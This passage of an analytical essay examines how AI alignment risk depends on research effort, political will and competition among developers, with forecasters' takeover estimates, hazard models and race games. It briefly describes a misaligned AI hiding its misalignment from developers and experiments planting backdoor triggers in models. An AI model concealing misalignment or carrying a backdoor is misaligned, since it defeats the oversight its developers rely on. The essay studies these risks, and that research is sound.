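A developer's effort is the largest tax it will accept, whatever tax a particular method imposes. Suppose a developer will accept a 10% increase in running costs, and the best safety method adds 30%. The developer won't use the method, however many researcher-years went into inventing it. If further research cuts the increase to 8%, the method will be adopted even though the developer's effort hasn't changed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise argues that developers are more likely to use a technique that is simple to add and does little damage to capabilities. Its method adds synthetic data to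 the existing training mix and needs no new algorithm.

The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Alignment tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with dividing the possible responses into finding ways to pay the tax and finding ways to reduce it. Persuading developers to pay more raises the forecast of effort. Reducing the tax means that the same willingness to pay achieves more, so a fall in a company's spending on the tax is poor evidence that it cares less about safety. That spending also leaves out research that universities, governments and charities fund.

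### Difficulty stated as effort

Some people have described difficulty as an amount of effort. In 2023 Chris Olah of Anthropic published a scale of difficulty that ran from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo program and P vs. NP to "impossible". P vs. NP is the mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Olah's comparison was informal, and he didn't say how much work each undertaking involved.

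*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Evan Hubinger, 2025) uses the same scale. It places alignment in the trivial or steam-engine range if alignment only requires training away bad behavior that people can easily detect. Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues that the evidence so far comes mostly from such easy cases and has not ruled out an Apollo-sized problem. He is somewhat skeptical that the problem is as hard as P vs. NP.

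*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* turns the labels into rough numbers, again with the help of language models:

| Undertaking | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P vs. NP so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

The AI total, which includes some research on how models learn, has a middle value of about 10,000 person-years. Steam-engine safety had absorbed that much work by the 1880s, when engineers were close to finished. Rocketry reached it around 1950, soon after American teams had test-fired captured German V-2 missiles. The post's author thinks AI safety looks less complete than steam-engine safety was then and further along than rocketry was, and guesses that 10–20% of the work is done. If progress is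 proportional to effort, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000 person-years.

Olah's scale also combines two things, how much work a problem takes and how hard it is to speed that work up with money and staff. Apollo ranks above steam-engine safety because it took more work. The author guesses that P vs. NP might take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in all, about as many as steam-engine safety and far fewer than Apollo, but it ranks above both because it may need new ideas that very few people are able to work on.

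In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), Sammy Martin expanded Olah's idea into a list of techniques. Martin defined difficulty as the complexity and effort needed to align AI well enough to reduce the danger from unaligned systems. At level 1, models turn out well by default, and at level 2, careful training on human feedback is enough. By level 6, overseers also need interpretability tools. At level 8, experiments no longer help and researchers need a theory in advance. Level 9 requires abandoning deep learning, and at level 10 alignment is impossible. The levels are only ranked, so level 6 isn't meant to be twice as hard as level 3. Martin suspected large jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8.

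Martin's 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, argues that the effort required rises faster at the higher levels. The techniques are more complicated, and researchers cannot yet observe the failures they are trying to prevent, so they have to study toy models that may be misleading. Results also become harder to check. At low levels, good scores on honesty tests may be enough, but at high levels even long, realistic simulations could give false reassurance. The follow-up calls the increase exponential, but it offers arguments for this rather than measurements. It also warns that some effort may reduce safety, since improving an inadequate technique could make AI more capable while hiding its misalignment.

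One reader replied that AI could do much of the extra work, so the effort required would rise less steeply with difficulty. Martin agreed that AI help could change this relationship a lot. If level-4 methods were enough to align an AI system that could then do the level-6 research, the effective difficulty would be level 4.

More recently, Canale has tried to measure the effort directly. The "alignment burden" is the amount of a stated resource that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. Canale models it as:

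B(N) = a × N^α

where N is a measure of capability, such as model size, and a and α are constants for a particular risk and method. If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, an α below 1 means that safety takes a shrinking share of it, and an α above 1 means a growing share. For one family of text classifiers, the computing power needed to keep the success rate of attacks below 10% grew with an α of 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. For language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), α was about −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated attitudes. The result for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was too uncertain to classify.

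Canale does not claim that these figures apply to frontier models, and shows that results from small models can be too optimistic. When the total burden is the sum of several such curves, the one with the largest α eventually dominates, though it may be barely noticeable at small sizes.

The effort required also depended heavily on what the trainer knew. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, in models of five sizes. Training that targeted the known trigger removed the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples, but safety training that did not use the trigger failed at four of the five sizes.

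## Published estimates of risk at different levels of effort

The most complete published estimates of how risk changes with effort come from a small group of people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, published one set in October 2025. He and his co-authors on the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* compared a similar list of plans in July 2026. In November the economist Li Gan fitted a model to numbers the AI Futures Project had published in August. These sources share authors and assumptions, so agreement between them is weak evidence that any of them is right.

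### Five levels of political will

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts possible futures by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to do about the danger. Each level comes with a plan suited to it:

| Plan | Who acts | What safety gets | How it is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff |
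| B | The US government | 1–3 years of lead time | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months of its own lead | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power | Getting safety research out of AI systems and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing | Trying to increase political will |

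A handoff here means leaving further safety work to AI systems that people have some reason to trust. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. That difference of 68 percentage points is larger than the 55-point difference between Nadia's estimates for low and high effort. He evidently thinks people could solve most of the problem with ten years and the will to use them.

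Even so, he recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, and he stresses the role of staff and leaders inside AI companies. Safety work helps most in situations that are likely to arise and in which someone can use the results. Only 7 points of risk would remain under Plan A, and almost nobody would be available to apply a new technique under Plan E.

The five levels differ in several ways at once. Between Plan D and Plan A, the actor changes from a few employees to a group of governments, the time available grows from almost none to a decade, and AI progress slows. The difference in risk reflects all these changes together, so readers can't infer from it how much an extra year would help if a small team inside a company were still doing the work.

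### The plans in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the United States and China delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 under an agreement that each can verify. The group recommends this plan, called Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen. Eli Lifland, a co-author, compared Plan A with the alternatives in a supplement, and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the supplement's figures. Some of the plan letters have changed meaning since Greenblatt's post. Plan B now means sabotaging China's AI program and spending the extra lead on safety, and a new Plan C+ slows American companies through domestic regulation.

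The table below shows the risk of a takeover, calculated from Lifland's chances of avoiding one. The odds are the range across five of the authors. The last column is the midpoint of each range, scaled up so that the midpoints add to 100%, multiplied by the corresponding risk.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk of takeover | Odds that it happens | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
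| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 28% | 3–15% | 3 points |
| B: sabotage | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% | 6 points |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% | 10 points |
| C: leading company slows down | about 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% | 10 points |
| D: race | about 1 year | 75% | 25–50% | 31 points |
| Overall | | | | 61% |

Choosing other odds within the ranges would keep the total between 56% and 67%. The 61% combines one person's risk estimates with five people's odds, so it isn't any one person's estimate. It also leaves out futures that fit none of these plans, including an indefinite halt to frontier development. On these numbers, Plan D accounts for about half of the total because it is the riskiest plan on the list and, according to all five authors, the most likely.

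The same numbers can be used to compare politics with research. Making Plan A five percentage points more likely and Plan D five points less likely would cut the overall risk by about 2.4 points. Research that lowered the risk under Plan D from 75% to 70% would cut the overall risk by about 2.1 points. Because these effects are similar, someone who accepted the estimates would need to ask which change is easier to bring about.

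Lifland also estimates that Plan D gets 200 researcher-years of safety work and Plan A gets a million. Computing power for safety work rises from 500,000 H100-years under Plan D to 100 billion under Plan A, where an H100 is a standard Nvidia AI chip. If only researcher-years mattered, the 5,000-fold increase in them would raise the chance of avoiding takeover from 25% to 72%, or about 13 points for each tenfold increase. That is about half the 25 points per tenfold increase on the invented log-uniform curve from earlier.

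Even this rough slope depends on what counts as a researcher. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, gives a figure of tens of billions of researcher-years, because it counts the work of billions of AI systems as capable as top human experts. With 20 billion researcher-years instead of a million, each tenfold increase would add only about 6 points.

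Plan C lasts only about a month longer than Plan D, yet Lifland's risk estimate for it is 15 points lower. The extra month alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A company that slows down at all while rivals are close behind is probably careful in other ways too, so a law that made a careless company wait a month might reduce risk by less than the table suggests.

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His 75% applies to a race in which developers spend at least 1% of their resources on safety, whereas Greenblatt's 75% applied to a world with almost no dedicated effort. Lifland treats spending less than that 1% as a separate and worse Plan E.

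### Where the authors disagree

Hamamoto also reports the authors' individual estimates of takeover risk. Under Plan D, they range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director). Under Plan C, Greenblatt estimates about 20%, while Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the lead author, estimate roughly 70%. Under Plan A, all the estimates fall between 19% and 30%.

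The five forecasters nearly agree about what a large, coordinated effort would achieve, but disagree by 45 points about what happens without one. They differ less about how much effort to expect. Larsen gives Plan D a 50% chance, and the other four give it between 25% and 30%. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo are only two points apart on how likely the race is, so their disagreement about it comes almost entirely from the curve.

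These individual figures aren't fully consistent. Greenblatt's 20% for Plan C is about as low as anyone's figure for Plan A, which seems to leave him little reason to prefer Plan A. Yet he calls Plan A a good plan and thinks pushing for something like it is worthwhile, according to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The most likely explanation is that the authors had different versions of the plans in mind, since the Plan C figures come from the scenario and the other figures come from Lifland's supplement. In the scenario, Lifland puts Plan C at about 50%, 10 points below his figure in the supplement.

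Kokotajlo gave another pair of numbers in an interview recorded in late July, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and cited roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it happens. The higher odds make sense because "something like it" covers more cases. But that wording can't explain why the risk is lower than any estimate the authors gave in the supplement, since looser versions of a plan would normally be more dangerous. The odds may also have changed since then, because Lawfare says Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

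Taken at face value, the interview figures mean that Plan A contributes between 0.75 and 3 percentage points to Kokotajlo's overall risk estimate. Almost all of his pessimism comes from the other 80–95% of cases. He thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but he expects people not to take it.

### Why a few months might not be enough

Kokotajlo's curve is steep because he thinks the work needs years. In the 80,000 Hours interview he argues that the most dangerous failures may be hidden, because a capable AI system that knew it was misaligned could conceal this until it no longer needed to. Developers would then not get the quick feedback that lets engineers fix ordinary faults. He also expects several changes of method between current systems and superintelligence. Developers may have to stop, reassess and restart training with a different design at some of these changes,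 and the delays would add up. Safety measures may also take time, for example by making training runs longer.

Kokotajlo thinks even a decade would probably be too short for all this if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each as good as a human expert and thinking 100 times as fast, could finish in a few years. But developers would first have to reach that level of capability with systems they could trust, and he thinks a race would not leave time for that.

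Nate Soares of MIRI doubts this part of the plan. As thezvi quotes him, he expects humans working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be to stop pursuing superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He thinks the best thing about Plan A is that it might produce evidence that alarms world leaders enough to shut development down. Soares and Kokotajlo could both support trying Plan A but draw different curves, because Soares thinks more research time does little good unless it leads people to stop.

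More time can also do harm. Astral Codex Ten warns that an agreement between rivals may collapse if it lasts too long. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia survived for decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The scenario assumes that a cheating government could hide about 1.5% of its chips and, by its calculation, would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let much smaller groups train dangerous systems, which would make any agreement impossible to verify. If these worries are right, the chance of success rises with the first years of delay and later falls.

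### From 75% to 40%

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a simpler pair of numbers to explain how a government might cap the risk companies take. It supposes that takeoff would last 18 months at full speed and that outside assessors put the chance of irreversible takeover at 75%. If the assessors could hold each company to a risk limit, the chance would fall to around 40% with the United States still ahead of China. With three frontier companies, a 40% total works out to an average of roughly 1% a month for each.

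The group offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is. It also acknowledges that 1% a month is enormous by ordinary standards. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The August figure of 40% is 15 points lower than the 55% Lifland gave for domestic regulation a month earlier. The August figure assumes a regime that works well, whereas the 55% is for Plan C+, which covers any domestic regulation that slows development by at least two months. Still, the gap matters because Gan fits his curve to just two points, the 75% and the 40%.

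### A model of the takeoff period

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a single AI developer whose computing power doubles every six months. With no regulation, the developer uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research.

Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI can automate coding, to 1, when it beats top experts at nearly all mental work. Quadrupling the computing power that goes to capability research only doubles the speed of that research. Better AI also speeds it up, so with the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast with the final system as with the first. At full speed, capability therefore rises slowly for a year and then quickly, with the developer covering the upper half of the range in the last three of the 18 months.

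Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. The safety yield is how much S grows in a month when safety research has its usual 5% share of computing power. Increasing that share has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because developers learn from studying the systems they already run, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share. Giving safety research all the computing power would therefore multiply its share by 20 but the speed of learning by only about 2.7.

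Danger enters as a hazard, the rate per month at which catastrophe strikes if it has not happened yet:

hazard = [danger of running the current system + danger of advancing to a stronger one] × e^(−S)

Running a system is dangerous for as long as people use it, and advancing capability adds danger in proportion to the size of the advance, regardless of its speed. Both dangers grow with capability, and safety knowledge (S) reduces both by the same factor. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves them, since e^(−0.69) is about one half. Safety knowledge gained early also reduces the danger from every later system.

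Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A 75% risk corresponds to an H of 1.386, and a 40% risk to an H of 0.511. Gan treats the AI Futures Project's 40% case as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research keeping its usual share and computing power staying constant, followed by a full-speed takeoff. He calculates that the pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40% if the yield were 0.086 a month. Twelve months at that rate multiply all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36, which lowers H from 1.386 to 0.493. The existing system adds 0.018 during the pause, bringing the total to 0.511.

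At this yield, eight months of ordinary safety research halve the later danger. The next table uses the same equation for other pause lengths and yields, always assuming a 75% risk at full speed.

| Pause at the start | Half the fitted yield | Fitted yield | Twice the fitted yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 6 months | 66% | 57% | 39% |
| 12 months | 57% | 40% | 17% |
| 24 months | 41% | 18% | 3.5% |

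Each column shows a success-given-effort curve as risk, which is one minus the probability of success. Two people who agreed that the world would pause for a year, and about everything else in the model, could still give risk estimates 40 percentage points apart if one thought research was four times as productive as the other did. If research produced no new knowledge, a year's pause would raise the risk slightly, to about 76%, because the existing system would be in use for longer.

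### Promising safety and speed together

A government that does not know the yield may still want to promise that the monthly danger will stay below a ceiling, and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake. Gan works out when the government can keep both promises.

The ceiling in his example is a hazard of 0.049 a month, shared among three companies. Running the final system with no safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, or about a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. That is 57 times the ceiling, so S has to reach at least 4.05, the natural logarithm of 57. Even with every chip doing safety research, S can grow by only 0.236 a month at the fitted yield, so reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months. The time available is 30 months, which includes 18 months for a full-speed takeoff and 12 months of permitted delay.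 If the yield were below 0.57 of the fitted value, S could not reach 4.05 in 30 months, and no rule could satisfy both the hazard ceiling and the limit on delay.

Reaching 0.57 doesn't guarantee success, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the final system. Gan therefore looks for a policy that works in practice. Under this policy, the developer spends a year using all its computing power for safety research and then follows the full-speed path exactly 12 months late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can still go to safety research. The developer keeps both promises as long as the yield is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The true minimum is between 0.57 and 0.69.

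At a yield of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. The pause that Gan used to fit the model also lasted 12 months but left a 40% risk, even with a higher yield. The policy leaves less risk because it gives safety research all the computing power for a year and seven-eighths afterward, while the pause gave it the usual 5%. Customers would get nothing until the takeoff ended, and over five years they would lose 13% of the value of the service. If the developer knew that the yield was at its fitted value, it could learn for 7.5 months instead, and the loss would fall to 4.1%. Better evidence about the yield would therefore matter a good deal even to someone who cared only about customers.

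The 0.57 does not depend on the full-speed risk being 75%. Gan gets the same bounds with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, because he sets the ceiling at whatever level uses up the year of delay. A less dangerous takeoff therefore has a stricter ceiling. The result shows how much protection a year can provide relative to the initial danger, not how large that danger is.

### How much weight the fitted yield can bear

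Gan got the 0.086 by converting the AI Futures Project's judgments into a monthly rate. He says his numbers show what the example implies and are not estimates. If the group had said 50% instead of 40%, the same equation would have given a yield of about 0.060, or 30% less.

Lifland's estimates provide a rough test of whether a single yield fits these forecasters' views. Plan C+ lasts about six months longer than Plan D and lowers the risk from 75% to 55%. Treating the extra time as a pause in Gan's equation gives a yield of about 0.094, close to Gan's. Plan A lasts about five years longer than Plan D but lowers the risk only to 28%, which gives a yield of about 0.028. At Gan's yield, five extra years would bring the risk below 4%.

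Lifland may think that later months of research achieve less than early ones, or that some danger would remain however long people worked. The comparison is crude because the plans also differ in many ways besides length. But it suggests that a curve fitted to a one-year delay should not be extrapolated to five years, even to describe what this group believes.

Some of Gan's simplifications would make his estimate of the danger too low. He counts hazard only until AI beats top experts, which assumes that the danger then ends, for instance because systems still under human control help to align their successors. He also assumes that the developer follows the rules. His assumption that the yield stays constant throughout the takeoff could err in either direction. The AI Futures Project expects safety research to go faster once smarter AI can help with it.

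### What experiments show about the slope

An experiment could in principle replace some of this guesswork, but it would have to vary the amount of safety work and measure how the danger changed. Recent results from Anthropic are relevant, though the company did neither of these things.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues used older Claude models to test how well different kinds of alignment training carry over to new situations. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though the test had the model face the dilemmas itself rather than give advice. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve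 the results of separate audits.

The study is encouraging about the slope because it shows that sensibly chosen training can have effects well beyond the examples used. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in a December 2026 update on the team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both can be true, since a method can work well in one set of experiments while most training still fails to carry over.

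In Gan's model, this is the question of how much of S survives as AI improves. His main calculations assume that knowledge gained at the start protects people from every later system at full strength. If only half of the protection from the year's pause carried over, later hazard would fall to 0.60 of its original level instead of 0.36, and the risk would be about 57% instead of 40%. Lindsey's remark is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but it is a general judgment that gives no rate, so it can't be used to choose between a half, a tenth and nine-tenths.

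The measurements in *Teaching Claude Why* cannot be used to estimate risk at a given level of effort either. The paper compares kinds of training, so its results are more about how to use a given amount of effort than how much effort to make. Canale's experiments come closer, because they measure how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed safety target. But in both cases the outcome is a test score, and turning a score into a probability of catastrophe requires an assumption about which failures the test leaves out.

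Suppose doubling training reliably cut a model's rate of misbehavior from 2% to 1%. The danger would also halve if the remaining failures were the same kind as those removed. But if training had mostly removed the failures testers could see, the rest would include the concealed misalignment that worries Kokotajlo, and the danger might hardly have changed.

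## How competition sets the level of effort

The estimates so far give the risk at a given level of effort, but they don't explain why developers would choose that level. Game theory can help, because each developer's best choice depends on what its rivals do. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still leave every developer worse off than if they had all been more careful.

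### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, regardless of what precautions the losers took.

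Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A losing team gets 1 − e if the winner succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

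s = µ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts, while the gain from a shortcut stays the same. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% risk of disaster, while five choose 0.2 and face an 80% risk.

Now suppose every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by lowering its own to s − Δ, for an expected payoff of s − Δ. If it loses, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s. These payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to try to win. With e = 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a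 third on average, so two teams now face an average risk of 67% instead of 50%. With five teams, the top two are a sixth apart on average, and the risk is 83%.

More teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, but they are less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five.

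The technical difficulty of safety affects the risk through µ. A high µ means that precautions slow a team down little compared with the differences in skill between teams. When teams know either all the capabilities or none of them, the risk depends only on the ratio of µ to the enmity e, so doubling µ has the same effect as halving e. With two teams, either change would cut the 50% risk to zero and the 67% risk to 42%.

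Enmity might fall if the winner had to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a pledge by every firm to give away much of any enormous profit from AI. By its formula, effective enmity would halve if firms pledged two-thirds of the prize to causes they value half as much as winning. But firms would have to trust the winner to pay, and a firm that rich might be able to disrupt legal proceedings.

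### Three labs and a prize

The teams in that model make a single choice, whereas *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts three competing labs into the takeoff model described earlier. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and leaves the rest for customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they survive, they compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value. Arriving first improves a lab's odds of winning. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

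| Case | Share for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

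The common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximizes the labs' combined expected value, without counting harm to anyone else. Even labs that cared only about money would therefore prefer a takeoff almost four times as long if the other labs had to slow down too.

Gan explains the difference by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard, H, before it is worth accepting. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% (0.0025 in H) is enough. A racing lab requires 8.3%, which is 33 times as much, for three reasons:

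| Reason for wanting to go faster | Reduction required for a month's delay |
|---|---|
| Discounting: later income is worth less | 0.25% |
| Danger borne by the other two labs | 0.50% |
| Contest for the prize | 7.5% |

These parts are not independent. Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected value by 2.5% by improving its odds. But the lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates for the industry, so it will give up that month only if doing so reduces the danger by three times as much, or 7.5%.

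For the same reason, the share of the extra risk attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If each lab first had to count all the danger it created, the risk would fall to 33%, and then removing the contest would account for only 39% of that improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%.

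Gan assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. He did not measure how much a head start is worth. The 7.5% is the part that discounting and shared danger cannot explain. The 6% risk under the common rule also relies on extrapolating the fitted safety yield to almost six years.

Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25%, which the common rule lowers to 3.8%. The gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and a racing lab requires seven times as much hazard reduction as the common rule, down from 33 times. The contest also accounts for less of the gap, 44% on average over the two orders. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, discounting and the neglect of other labs' losses are enough to push research above 50% without any contest. Someone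 who thinks alignment is fairly easy should therefore expect fast development even if arriving first brings no special reward.

### Rules that leave speed free

Requiring more safety research reduces risk less if labs speed up in response. When Gan raises the share of its computing power that every lab spends on safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs put all the rest into capability research, raising that share to 75%. The risk falls only to 53.6%. Interpolating between his results suggests that it would have fallen to about 46% if capability research had stayed at 50%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. Gan expects voluntary audits, including those in a September 2026 White House accord, to have a similarly limited effect if each lab can still choose its own speed.

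Restraint by one lab also achieves little, because the other two still compete with each other. If one of the three adopts the common rule's 0.06% by itself, it no longer adds much danger, and the other two reduce their research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction that would follow if the rule bound all three labs.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about commitments by a single company. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, so going faster directly reduces safety. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists teach, a firm that credibly commits to more safety leads its rivals to slow down as well, which can benefit them all. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the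 prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value, and by speeding up if it is small. His main example lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, so forecasting how rivals would react requires some knowledge of the market.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors agree with Armstrong and colleagues that having more competitors usually makes a race more dangerous. They also find that above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects to be made worse off by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below that threshold and more dangerous when it is above.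 A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with only two or three developers.

### Racing when safety gets easier

Any feature of alignment that changes how much safety a month of delay adds will also change how fast labs choose to go. Gan tests this by varying this safety yield while holding the prize and the underlying danger fixed. The takeoff periods in the table come from his formula for arrival dates.

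| Safety yield, compared with the fitted value | Risk at 50% research | Research share the labs choose | Takeoff period | Risk at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 85.7% | 95% | 14.6 months | 89.1% |
| Fitted value | 75.0% | 50% | 18.0 months | 75.0% |
| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 61% | 16.9 months | 66.1% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 78% | 15.6 months | 59.1% |
| Twice | 31.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 44.0% |

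Doubling the yield would cut the risk from 75% to 31.6% if the labs kept their speed. But with much less risk remaining, a month's delay would remove less of it, so the labs speed up to the 95% limit and the risk falls only to 44%. The extra speed cancels 12 of the 43 percentage points of risk reduction.

Labs also race as fast as they can when the yield is lowest, because they then learn too little from a month's delay to justify falling behind. Effort, measured as the length of the takeoff, is highest at the fitted yield and lower on both sides. So in the model, easier alignment can make developers either more or less careful, depending on the starting yield.

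How labs respond to the yield affects the overall probability. Suppose someone thinks the yield is equally likely to be 0.75 or 2 times the fitted value. They will estimate the overall risk at 59% if they assume that labs put half their computing power into capability research in either case, and at 67% if they assume that labs adjust that share to the yield.

### When danger can stop a race

In a different model, safety progress has the opposite effect on racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, g, which is slower than the firms' maximum speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm passes the threshold. After that, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard stays the same or rises as that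 firm gets further above the threshold. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

The firms' behavior depends on the "effective hazard", a number that summarizes how much danger reduces the value of racing from the threshold. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace from a level start, because either would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is not an equilibrium. Between the two limits, racing and pacing (staying level with the threshold) are both equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

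With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the maximum speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 0.9 of the maximum, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to sustain restraint. Firms that keep to the threshold then develop almost as fast as firms that race, so racing gains them little. In Gan's model, a higher yield makes a month of delay less valuable because it leaves less danger to remove. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress lets firms that keep to the threshold develop faster without any danger. Safety research can therefore make a race more or less intense, depending on whether it mostly makes reckless development less dangerous or careful development faster.

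Even when danger is high, the leader may prefer to keep racing if capability is already far above the threshold, because it might have to pause for too long and face too much danger during the pause. The result is therefore less reassuring for anyone who thinks safety research is already badly behind.

In the middle range, the problem is trust. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3396 by slowing down temporarily and 0.3448 by racing (both relative to its current profits). Slowing down would earn it 1.5% less, which is enough to make it race, although both firms would do better if both kept to the safe pace.

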